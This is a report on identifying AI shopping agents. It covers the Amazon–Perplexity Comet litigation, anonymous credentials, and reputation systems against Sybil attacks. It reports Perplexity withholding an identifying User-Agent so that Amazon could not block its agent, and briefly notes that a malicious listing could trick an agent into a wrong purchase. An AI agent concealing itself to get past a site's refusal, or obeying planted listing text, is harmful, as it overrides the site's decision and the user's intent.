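In all the schemes described so far, Ana's agent would show the camera seller something extra, such as a signed permission, a company's name or a record of past sales. Some companies, identity specialists and civil-liberties groups think the seller should accept what a browser already shows, or very little more.

Perplexity, an AI search company, holds that an agent is its user's tool and doesn't need its own identity. Flanagan worries that identifiers will let services link a person's activities and infer their intentions from those activities. Digital-rights groups fear that whoever approves agents will gain control over who may use the web.

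A site that asks an agent to identify itself might require it to declare that it is software, to name the company that runs it, or to name its user. Someone may accept one of these requirements and reject the others.

### The agent as a tool

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user. If Ana may open a listing and click "buy", so may software acting on her instructions. On this view, a shop has no more reason to ask which agent she uses than which password manager she uses.

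Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Perplexity compared its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant does much more than passively display pages, and that Perplexity itself had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

Amazon has a point that shopping through an agent differs from shopping through a browser. Safari fills in an address that Ana saved, at a checkout she chose, whereas her agent decides which of forty cameras to buy, and a malicious listing might trick it into buying the wrong one. An agent is more like a browser when it only finds a page and reads it to her.

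Treating the agent as a mere tool can also leave Ana less protected, because a shop that can't tell the agent's clicks from hers can't hold the agent to her 300-euro limit or ask her to confirm an unusual order.

### How Amazon and Perplexity ended up in court

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon asked Perplexity in late 2024 to stop using its agents on Amazon's store, and that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet.

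According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without permission or exceeded its permission, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

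On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found the question close but thought Amazon was likely to win. The Assistant had customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's, and she didn't think the customers' permission was enough.

Chesney drew on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook accounts, with their owners' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, Chesney concluded that Amazon's letter had ended any right of access Perplexity could claim through its users. Perplexity objected that this reasoning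 would let any platform shut out outside agents, whatever its users wanted.

The order banned the Assistant from Amazon.com and required Perplexity to destroy the data that Comet had obtained there (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The Ninth Circuit paused the order while Perplexity appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

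### The Ninth Circuit's decision

The appeal turned on how Comet works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and three other organisations explained this in an amicus brief, a submission from outsiders who want to help a court decide. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) divides Comet into a browser and an Assistant, which both run on the user's computer, and Perplexity's AI systems, which run on its own servers. If Ana used Comet to look for a camera on Amazon, they would work together as follows:

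1. Her browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send it back to her computer.
4. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, and the browser sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's in this account. Ana's password also stays on her own computer.

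On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion followed a 2021 Supreme Court decision in taking "access" to mean entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without permission, which means a person, and the judges regarded the Assistant as a tool, however advanced. In the judges' view, the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity had not entered them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

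The claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but it still applies only to a person who gains access or causes it.

The judges were also wary of interpreting a criminal law too broadly. Courts resolve ambiguities in such laws in favour of the accused, and this one applies to both civil and criminal cases. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's concern that a ruling for Amazon could expose users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

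Amazon had not shown that it needed urgent protection either. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges found its evidence of harm weak and abstract, including the risk that the Assistant would miss the best price. They also found its security concerns unconvincing. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

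Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court refused on 10 September.

### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling gives agents no general right to go unidentified, because the judges decided who had accessed Amazon's computers but did not decide whether an agent may conceal what it is. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, they considered only who was likely to win on the evidence so far.

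The result depends heavily on Comet's design. If Ana's shopping agent ran in its operator's data centre and loaded the seller's pages from there, the operator's own computers would contact the seller, and the court left open whether that would count as access. It also left open the case of an agent that acts more independently of its user. The seller would see much the same purchase either way, so the agent's design is an awkward basis for a legal rule.

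Amazon can still sue for breach of contract. In a footnote, the judges confirmed that it may regulate access through its terms of service for users. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray and WSGR Data Advisor also mention these possible claims:

- trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, here Amazon's computers
- tortious interference, such as disrupting Amazon's contracts with its customers
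- unfair competition
- breaking the copyright law that forbids people to get around technical locks

Suing for breach of contract has worked before. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit ruled that hiQ's collection of public LinkedIn profiles was not access without authorization under the CFAA. Ropes & Gray point out that hiQ still lost the larger dispute. The district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

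Treating the user as the one who acts also shifts legal risk to the user. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision as better law than Chesney's. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's customers. If Ana is the one who accessed the shop, she may also have broken its rules.

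Goldman sees no easy answer. If sites can enforce any rule they write, people may have to check every site's terms before visiting. But Amazon stated its refusal clearly, and sites need some power to refuse visitors in order to fend off attacks.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, customers saw a popup stating that an unauthorized agent's access violated the conditions of use they had agreed to.

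The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August decision relied on an account of what those servers do. No later ruling in the case was known as of early December.

### Amazon's reasons for wanting disclosure

Amazon says that an outside company that offers to buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which do the same with airlines.

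The comparison with delivery apps suits some agents better than others. A delivery app has its own relationship with the restaurant and passes on the customer's order. With Comet, Ana would remain Amazon's customer, using her own account and card. An agent that collects her money and orders under its own name is much more like a delivery app.

Amazon also raised security concerns in its letter of 31 October 2025 (Amazon, 2025). It complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It added that Perplexity, by hiding the agent, was interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage the risk. EFF's brief partly addresses this by describing the password as staying on the customer's computer. But a company's terms can permit more than its current software does, and Amazon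 can't inspect that software.

Amazon made similar complaints about Meta's Muse assistant, saying that it does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse uses passwords from secure storage and can't see them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes Amazon's block as part of a larger fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

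If Amazon knew an agent's name, it could trace a run of strange orders to that agent, warn the customers who use it and pause only that agent. Amazon still would not know how the agent's operator stores passwords. Disclosure therefore helps Amazon respond to security problems, but that does not justify excluding an agent that has done nothing wrong.

Amazon has a better argument based on its right to set terms. A shop that may refuse agents can hardly use that right unless it knows when it is dealing with one. If Perplexity hides the Assistant, it decides for Amazon whether to let the agent in.

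Perplexity suspects that Amazon has a commercial motive, because agents do not look at advertisements. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS. FindLaw reports that Amazon disputed that motive and said it was worried about a degraded shopping experience. In its letter, Amazon gave the example that Comet did not offer customers the option to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Amazon may well care about both its advertising income and the shopping experience, and a shop is normally free to protect its income. But if income is part of the motive, customers have less reason to assume that a rule against agents exists to protect them.

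### What an identifier can reveal about its user

Flanagan doesn't oppose all identification, but thinks that some of the purposes for which sites want it may not require an identity at all.

The danger is that sites will collect private information about the people using agents. Flanagan gives the examples of someone whose disability makes websites hard to use, a contractor looking for work without telling current clients, and someone working out whether they can afford to retire. Trackers and data brokers already infer such things from browsing. An agent can make this easier because its requests may explicitly include the person's goal and limits, and which decisions the person was willing to hand over.

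If Ana's agent uses the same identifier at the camera seller, a pharmacy and a recruitment site, each learns something minor about her. By comparing records, they can learn that somebody who takes a particular medicine is looking for a job and has 300 euros to spend, and they can get her name from the delivery address.

Supporters of identification can reply that identifying the software does not identify the user. Flanagan accepts this, but warns that the information agents exchange to establish trust could still expose the user. The risk also depends on what the identifier refers to. The shopping agent's web address reveals very little about Ana if a million people use the agent, but if she runs her own agent under her own domain, the address identifies her on every site it visits. An identifier for one instance, as Chan and colleagues propose, is harmless for a half-hour session but works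 like a name if the same instance serves her for a year.

### Proving a spending limit without giving a name

The seller's legitimate questions conflict less with Ana's privacy than they seem to, because cryptography can let her agent prove one fact in a credential without revealing the rest. The seller may only need to know that someone it trusts has authorised the agent to spend up to 300 euros.

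With selective disclosure, the agent shows some of the facts in a credential and hides the rest. Ana's payment provider starts by making a hash of each fact:

h = SHA-256(salt ‖ fact ‖ value)

The salt is a long random number, different for each fact. The provider signs the list of hashes and gives the agent the salts and values. To prove the limit, the agent shows the seller the signed list and the salt and value for "limit: 300". The seller hashes the salt and value together and checks that the result is on the list. It also sees the hashes for Ana's name and date of birth but can't reverse them. If the hashes had been made without salts, the seller could hash every common name and look for a match.

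This still reveals the exact spending limit, which the seller could use to raise its price. The provider could instead sign several separate statements, such as "may spend at least 200" and "may spend at least 300", and the agent would reveal only the one it needs.

The seller also sees the provider's signature, which is the same each time the agent uses the credential, so two sellers that compare records can tell that they dealt with the same customer. To prevent this, the provider could issue a hundred single-use copies with different salts and signatures. But if the provider kept a list of which copies it gave to Ana, sellers that shared their records with the provider could still trace her.

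Anonymous credentials are designed to prevent this too. One old method, the blind signature, has the provider sign a number without seeing it. The provider publishes two numbers, *e* and *N*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, when all calculations keep only the remainder after division by *N*. The agent picks a random serial number *n* and a random disguise *r*, and the two sides proceed as follows:

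1. The agent computes b = H(n) · rᵉ, where H is a hash function, and sends *b* to the provider. The factor rᵉ hides H(n).
2. The provider checks that Ana has permission to spend 300 euros and returns bᵈ, which equals H(n)ᵈ · r.
3. The agent divides by *r*. It now has s = H(n)ᵈ, a valid signature on a number that the provider has never seen.
4. The agent shows the seller *n* and *s*. The seller checks that sᵉ = H(n).

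The provider can't read what it signs, so it uses a separate key for each kind of permission. A signature made with its 300-euro key means only "authorised up to 300 euros". To prevent the agent from using the token twice, the seller sends *n* to the provider, which keeps a list of used numbers. The provider learns that one of its customers has used a token at the camera shop, but it can't use the token to tell which one.

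Newer schemes let an agent keep one credential and make a fresh proof from it for each seller. The agent can prove that its spending limit is at least the agreed price without revealing the limit, and two proofs from the same credential share nothing that would link them. The agent should only do this for a price it is ready to pay, because a seller that could demand proofs for any price could find a limit between 1 and 512 euros in nine questions by halving the range each time.

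| What the agent shows | What the seller learns | Can two shops link the visits? | Can shops and the provider link them together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signed permission | Everything in it | Yes | Yes |
| Selective disclosure, same copy each time | The chosen facts | Yes | Yes |
| Selective disclosure, a new copy each time | The chosen facts | No | Yes |
| Blind-signed token or fresh proof | The proven fact | No | No |

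### How shops could still recognise Ana

The last two columns of the table cover only the credential itself. The seller of the used camera also needs a delivery address, which any shop that has sent Ana a parcel can match to her. Her card number, her IP address or a cookie in her browser may also identify her. If the provider issued only one token in the minute before the purchase, it can use the timing to guess whose token it was.

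An unusual permission can also identify Ana. If 10,000 people received the same 300-euro token today, the seller knows only that its buyer is one of them. If only one person has a permission for 287 euros of photographic equipment that expires at 00:14, the permission identifies that person almost as well as a name. The precise permissions that protect Ana from her agent can therefore make her easier to recognise. Standard amounts and expiry times would help, but they would make the permissions somewhat less precise.

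None of these methods hides Ana from the company that runs her agent. Comet, for example, sends screenshots and instructions to Perplexity. On 30 November, Chen (2026) reported in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that a class action, separate from Amazon's case, disputes how well Comet's setting for access to browsing history works.

Full anonymity also makes it hard to exclude a cheat. If every visit looks new, the camera seller can't refuse the person who defrauded it yesterday. A compromise is a separate pseudonym for each site, which the agent computes from a secret and the site's name:

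pseudonym = H(secret ‖ camera-seller.example)

The agent would also prove that the secret belongs to a valid credential, without revealing the secret. The camera seller would see the same pseudonym whenever Ana's agent returned and could block it. The pharmacy would see a different one, so the two shops couldn't link her visits by comparing pseudonyms, as they could if every shop received the same hashed user ID. But a fraudster who obtains ten credentials also gets ten pseudonyms, so someone has to limit how many credentials each person can have, for instance with the personhood credentials covered in the discussion of easily created identities.

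### Who decides which agents may enter

Anonymous credentials still need an issuer, and each site decides which issuers to trust. If most shops accept tokens from only three payment companies, those companies can decide whose agents can use those shops, even though they can't see which shops an agent visits.

In a related argument, EFF and its co-signatories warned the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's reading of the law would give companies a veto over how people use publicly available information. In 2020, for example, Facebook used anti-hacking laws to threaten the small developer of the Friendly Social Browser because the browser changed how Facebook looked to its users. EFF said sites could use the same power against password managers and screen readers. Airlines have also brought CFAA cases against services that help people compare fares.

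The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute were more concerned about journalism and research. The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) repeats a warning from the LinkedIn case that platforms with full control over their data could create information monopolies. It also argues that automated tools mostly do what a person could do by hand, but at a scale that makes it possible to investigate a large platform.

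Some of that research would be difficult with tools that identified themselves. EFF's brief describes how ProPublica's reporters wrote software that behaved like an ordinary Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. The brief also cites a study that sent automated enquiries to Airbnb hosts and found them 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. A company that could recognise such a test could show it different results.

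The briefs opposed liability for hacking, which is a separate matter from rules on identification. But a site that can reliably recognise an agent can exclude it without going to court, and Amazon has done this to agents that identify themselves. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Amazon added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live web pages for a user. Such a rule works only against an agent that uses its real name. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

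Perplexity therefore had good reason to expect that the string Amazon wanted would get the Assistant blocked. Amazon also competes with the agents it excludes, through its shopping assistant, Rufus, and Buy for Me, a feature that buys from other retailers. According to The Information, those retailers can opt out at any time. Amazon could fairly say that it opted out of Comet and Perplexity ignored it. But a small shop may not know it has to opt out of Buy for Me.

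If the camera seller turns away agents, Ana can buy from somebody else, and the seller loses the sale. The gatekeeper argument is much more persuasive when one company's decision applies across thousands of sites, or when a shop is so large that customers can't easily avoid it.

*DRAFT Charter*, an early charter for the working group behind the standard for signing web requests, calls for particular attention to barriers that new bots and sites might face. It states that the design should not create new "choke points" around the identity of automated visitors.

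The signing method itself largely meets this aim. An operator needs a domain and a key, but doesn't need permission from Cloudflare, Google or the working group. Managing keys is still a burden for small operators, and people without a domain need someone else to host their keys.

A signature doesn't show whether an unfamiliar operator is trustworthy, so many sites will rely on the judgement of a company such as Cloudflare. When Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of Verified bots, it gave a reason that many site owners would support, but the removal shows that one company can change how an operator appears to many sites at once.

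The working group excluded reputation from the standard, which left this power to companies. Site owners can limit it by overriding a default list or using several lists. The draft charter also committed the group to covering the system's effects on the openness of the web in its advice on running the system, but that advice is behind schedule.

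## Whether reputation can work when new identities are cheap

A public record of past conduct protects a buyer only if a dishonest seller can't fabricate a good record or abandon a bad one. When new identities are free, the seller can do both. Researchers studied these problems in the early 2000s, when strangers had begun to trade files and goods over the internet. Most of their results depend on how difficult or expensive it is to get a new identity, so they apply to AI agents too.

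### Why a stranger can't prove that it is only one party

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) asks how a computer could tell that two strangers on a network are not the same party. The paper assumes that every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. Even then, a computer that only exchanges messages knows other parties by the identities they present, and one party can present several.

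If no authority vouches for identities, Ana's agent can test each one itself or accept those that others vouch for.

To check for itself that two identities belong to different parties, an agent has to set them a task that a single party could not do for both. It could send each a different puzzle that takes a minute of computing to solve. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If that is someone with a laptop, a party with 10,000 times a laptop's computing power can pass as 10,000 participants. The agent also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise someone with a single laptop can solve one puzzle under one name at noon, another under a second name at 12:01, and so on indefinitely.

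Vouching adds further problems. If the agent accepts any newcomer that ten accepted identities vouch for, a group that gets ten identities through the puzzle test can then vouch for as many more as it wants. Even one attacker with an ordinary laptop can gain extra identities if the honest participants hold their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants, the attacker can approach them in 100 groups of ten, using a different name with each group, and get 100 identities that ten participants each vouch for.

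Douceur concludes that participants can prevent this without a central authority only if three conditions hold:

- All parties have nearly equal resources.
- Everyone tests everyone else at the same time.
- An identity that relies on vouching needs more vouchers than there are faulty or dishonest parties in the whole system.

Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system, and they suit AI agents especially badly. A small program can call a model in somebody else's data centre, so testing the program's own computing power is little help in working out who is behind it. Many agents also exist for only a few minutes.

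This result means that Ana's agent can't tell how many separate reviewers there are, and 500 good reviews may all come from one. A reputation score could still work if extra identities did not improve it, or if some authority limited how many identities each party could have.

### What honest newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied cheats who come back under new names. In each round of their model, strangers are paired at random, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. Two cheats earn nothing. Everyone can look up any name's history, but new names are free, and a cheat who takes one looks exactly like a real newcomer.

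If names were permanent, players could refuse to cooperate with anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone would behave. If players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating with everybody after a single offence, which would deter cheating in theory, but one malicious player or one accident would then end cooperation for everyone.

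Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat them, and the newcomers accept this because they will be established players later. Real markets have gentler versions of this. An eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and people who trade playing cards by post expect the trader without a reputation to send first.

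The dues make honest newcomers worse off, although they have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large market where people sometimes make mistakes. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff falls from 1 to about

1 − α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of participants leave each round, that is 0.95. The loss looks small because cheating in this model gains only 1 more than an honest deal. But a seller who ships Ana a box of bricks instead of her order may gain as much as from ten honest sales.

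A simpler calculation shows what happens then. Suppose that a seller in good standing earns 1 a round and that one fraud brings in an extra 10. The seller values each round's income at 0.95 of the previous round's, perhaps because the business might close. The future income from a good name is then worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …, which adds up to 19. If the seller cheats and restarts under a name that earns nothing for *k* rounds, the future is worth only 19 × 0.95ᵏ. Restarting therefore costs

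19 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

A probation of 14 rounds makes this 9.7, so fraud still pays. With 15 rounds it is 10.2, and fraud no longer pays.

| Extra gain from one fraud | Probation needed | Share of an honest newcomer's total earnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 rounds | 26% |
| 10 | 15 rounds | 54% |
| 15 | 31 rounds | 80% |
| 18 | 58 rounds | 95% |
| 20 | None is long enough | – |

No probation is long enough to deter a seller from cheating for a gain of 20, because even a seller that could never trade again would lose only 19. Honest sellers have to serve the same probation because nobody can tell them from returning cheats, and the last column shows how much they lose by it.

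Deterrence depends heavily on the seller's patience. If the seller values each round at 0.99 of the one before, a good name is worth 99, and 23 rounds of probation deter cheating that would gain 20. At 0.9, a good name is worth 9, and no probation deters cheating that would gain 10. Reputation therefore works best on companies that plan to stay in business and worst on operators that plan to disappear soon.

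The calculation also assumes that the seller commits one fraud at a time, but a selling agent could take fifty orders in the minute before the first complaint and gain 500. Limiting unfinished orders would help. Letting an agent's authority grow with its record, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, would have a similar effect, though in Friedman and Resnick's model such slow starts waste more than dues that go to established players.

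This also assumes that the seller uses one name at a time. An operator could start fifty names today and let them wait out their probation while its main name keeps earning. If probation only means waiting, the operator can cheat under its main name and switch to another, losing almost nothing. Newcomers therefore have to give something up, for example by selling at a loss or delivering before they are paid.

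### EigenTrust and its trusted starting points

A more ambitious approach is to weight each rating by the reputation of whoever gave it, so that praise from 500 unknown agents counts for little. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a score that works this way, designed for file-sharing networks where malicious participants were offering fake files.

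Each participant, or peer, counts its good downloads from every other peer and subtracts the bad ones. Call the result for peer *i*'s view of peer *j* sᵢⱼ. The system turns negative results into zero and divides by the total, so that each peer has exactly one unit of trust to give out:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₘ max(sᵢₘ, 0)

It then repeats the following step until the scores stop changing:

t⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − a) Cᵀ t⁽ᵏ⁾ + a p

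Here *t* is the list of scores and *C* is the table of cᵢⱼ values. The superscript T means that the system adds up the trust each peer receives. The list *p* divides one unit among peers that the designers trust from the start, and *a* is the weight they give to that list. Each peer's score is the share of time a visitor would spend there if, at each step, it jumped to a pre-trusted peer with probability *a* and otherwise followed the current peer's trust.

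Take four peers. A is pre-trusted and *a* is 0.2. A has dealt only with B. B has had three good deals with A and one with X, so it gives them 0.75 and 0.25 of its trust. X and Y are accomplices who praise only each other. The final scores have to satisfy four equations:

```text
A = 0.8 × 0.75 × B + 0.2
B = 0.8 × A
X = 0.8 × (0.25 × B + Y)
Y = 0.8 × X
```

The solution is A = 0.38, B = 0.31, X = 0.17 and Y = 0.14. Changing the starting point, or removing B's one deal with X, changes the outcome completely.

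| Situation | A | B | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is pre-trusted | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| A is pre-trusted and B has dealt only with A | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Nobody is pre-trusted (a = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X is pre-trusted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without a pre-trusted peer, the accomplices end up with all the trust, because some reaches them from B and none leaves their group. Even when A is pre-trusted, one honest deal with B earns them almost a third of the total. Kamvar and colleagues call pre-trusted peers essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. On the open internet, somebody would have to decide whose agents to pre-trust, and would hold power much like Cloudflare's.

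In simulations with 40% malicious peers, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. The attackers did better when some of them supplied good files to earn trust, then passed that trust to accomplices who supplied the fakes.

When new identities are free, honest newcomers can struggle to build a reputation. EigenTrust gives newcomers a chance by sending 10% of downloads to peers with a score of zero. An attacker can fill that group with thousands of identities, using each to send one fake file before abandoning it. If ten honest newcomers share the group with 9,990 fakes, each newcomer receives about one download in 100,000 and can hardly build a record. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new identity solve a test that people can pass and computers can't, but that would not help in a market where the honest newcomers are also software.

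### Why a score that treats everyone alike can't resist fakes

EigenTrust gives some peers special treatment from the start. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a score can't fully resist fake identities if it is symmetric, meaning that it treats everyone alike. As Traupman explains, relabelling the participants under such a score does not change anybody's reputation. The score depends only on the pattern of ratings, as in the basic version of PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages.

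The proof works by copying the whole network:

1. Suppose that a cheat, V, has a lower score than an honest seller, W.
2. V creates a fake twin of every participant, including W, and copies every rating among them. There are now two identical networks with no ratings between them.
3. If everyone swapped places with their twin, the pattern would look exactly the same. A symmetric score must therefore give W and W's twin equal scores.
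4. V controls W's twin. It used to rank below W, and now it has an identity that ranks level with W.

This argument applies to every symmetric score except those that never rank anyone above anyone else, which are useless. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the result, in which no symmetric score is safe even if the attacker can add only one identity.

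The proof ignores costs such as a fee that a real platform might charge a cheat for posting each copied rating. It also covers only information that the attacker can copy. V can copy a review of W but can't copy W's passport or a payment that W received from a real customer. A scoring system can therefore avoid the result by using evidence that is expensive or hard to fake, or by starting from parties that the person asking already trusts.

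### Scores that start from Ana's own contacts

Maximum flow is one way to do the latter. It treats trust as water and each trusting relationship as a pipe with limited capacity. A seller's score is the most water that could flow to it from Ana's agent through all the pipes between them.

Suppose X creates 1,000 fake agents that each trust X up to a million. If the only pipe from honest parties into this group has a capacity of 5, X's score can't exceed 5, no matter how many pipes X adds within the group. The copying trick fails too, because the fake twins have no pipe from Ana's agent.

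X can still connect every fake so that each also scores 5 when Ana's agent looks it up, filling her search results with 1,000 sellers that are all X. It may also be able to lower a rival's score. Suppose the rival scores 6, of which 5 flows through X, while X scores 5. X can split into one identity that receives trust and another that passes it on, with no pipe between them. The rival's score then falls to 1, and X ranks higher. Loiseau therefore describes maximum flow as preventing an attacker from using fakes to raise its own score, but not its rank.

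Maximum flow also doesn't help newcomers, who most need a reputation system. If Ana's agent has never dealt with anyone, no pipes lead out of it, so every seller scores zero. A new seller that nobody trusts yet scores zero with every buyer, however honest it is.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* is more hopeful. It gives a protocol that lets honest users deal with one another reliably while limiting the damage from each malicious user. Because the limit applies to each user, it is most valuable where somebody also limits how many identities one party can use.

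### Using payments as evidence

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the flow idea to agents. The researchers collected records of 66 million payments made through x402, a system in which a web service requires a small payment before it answers a request. The payments totaled $6.1 million over 157 days in 2026, with a median of one cent.

If Ana's agent has paid service P, Anduin finds other buyers that have paid P and looks at what else they buy. The amounts paid limit how much trust can flow along each path. To get a good score with Ana, a cheat has to send fake customers to spend real money at services she already uses. The cheat's score can never exceed the total it spends there, even if it invents a million customers. By contrast, Ramji and colleagues report that a fraction of a cent can be enough to manipulate a median score in existing agent markets.

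They tested several versions of Anduin on 813 buyers. About 23% of the time, the service that the best version ranked first was the new one the buyer chose next. A simple count of shared customers did equally well, but an attacker could reach the top of all 813 buyers' lists for $358. With the best version of Anduin, the same attack cost $8,259, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent. Pure maximum flow picked the right service only about 5% of the time, because it gave several services tied scores for 78% of the buyers.

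This is good evidence that payment records can make fake customers expensive. But the proof assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's service, so it doesn't cover a seller that builds up real trade and then starts to cheat. A payment also doesn't show that the customer was satisfied. The attacker may get something useful for the money it spends at other services, which would make the net cost of the attack lower than the figures given.

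Such a system rarely has enough data, as the small test group shows. Of 136,646 buyers in the records, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days, and only 813 of those tried an established service that was new to them. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list of services, so Ana would need to trust a central judge for her first purchase.

### Friendships as a defence

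Another group of defences relies on social networks. SybilGuard and SybilRank start from participants known to be honest and follow random paths along their connections. The assumption is that an attacker can easily create fake accounts and connect them to each other, but finds it harder to persuade honest people to connect to them. Few paths will then cross from the honest part of the network to the fake part. SybilLimit, a successor to SybilGuard, lets in roughly 10 to 30 fake accounts for each connection between the two parts in a network of a million users.

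According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), this approach assumes that honest participants are well connected to one another, and attacks at the edge of the network can defeat it. Li, Mittal and colleagues add that attackers can persuade people to connect with them. The approach would suit shopping agents even less, because their job is to deal with strangers. If every purchase counts as a connection, an attacker can get thousands of connections to honest participants by selling cheap goods.

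### Making identities expensive

All these scores work better when each identity costs money. The price has to be much higher to stop whitewashing than to stop fake reviews. At 30 euros per identity, 500 fake reviewers cost 15,000 euros, far too much for someone selling used cameras. But a seller who has just cheated Ana out of 280 euros will readily pay 30 for a new name.

An entry fee would have to be at least as high as the gain from a fraud. In the probation example, a fee of 10 would replace the 15 rounds without income. Friedman and Resnick point out that a single fee can't suit both rich and poor participants. Suppose money matters a hundredth as much to a rich participant as to a poor one. A fee of 100 then matters to the rich participant only as much as a fee of 1 would to the poor one, which in Friedman and Resnick's model is just enough to cancel the gain from cheating once. A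 poor participant who expects to earn 10 in total will stay away rather than pay 100.

Friedman and Resnick prefer fees to deposits because with a fee nobody has to judge whether a seller has cheated. For the camera sale, a deposit still seems better because a fee of 280 euros would drive out almost every small seller.

Another option is to tie each identity to a physical device by building a secret key into a chip. A new identity then costs as much as a new device, minus the resale value of the old one. Douceur notes that such schemes still rely on a central authority, because everyone must trust the manufacturer to put a different key in each chip. They also suit agents poorly, because one server may run agents for a thousand customers. If those agents all share the server's key, one customer's bad behavior damages the reputation of the rest. If the chip can approve a new key for each agent,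 new identities no longer require new devices.

Systems that depend on something being scarce can also fail when an outsider makes it plentiful. One storage network that Douceur discusses identified computers partly by their IP addresses, and a proposed privacy feature could have let each computer use many addresses. A shop that treats every card number as a different customer would have the same problem if banks issued disposable numbers.

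### One credential per person

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it reviewed either recommended trusted certification or offered no solution. Certification could in principle stop Sybil attacks completely, but the certifier has to make sure nobody gets two certificates, and Douceur did not explain how.

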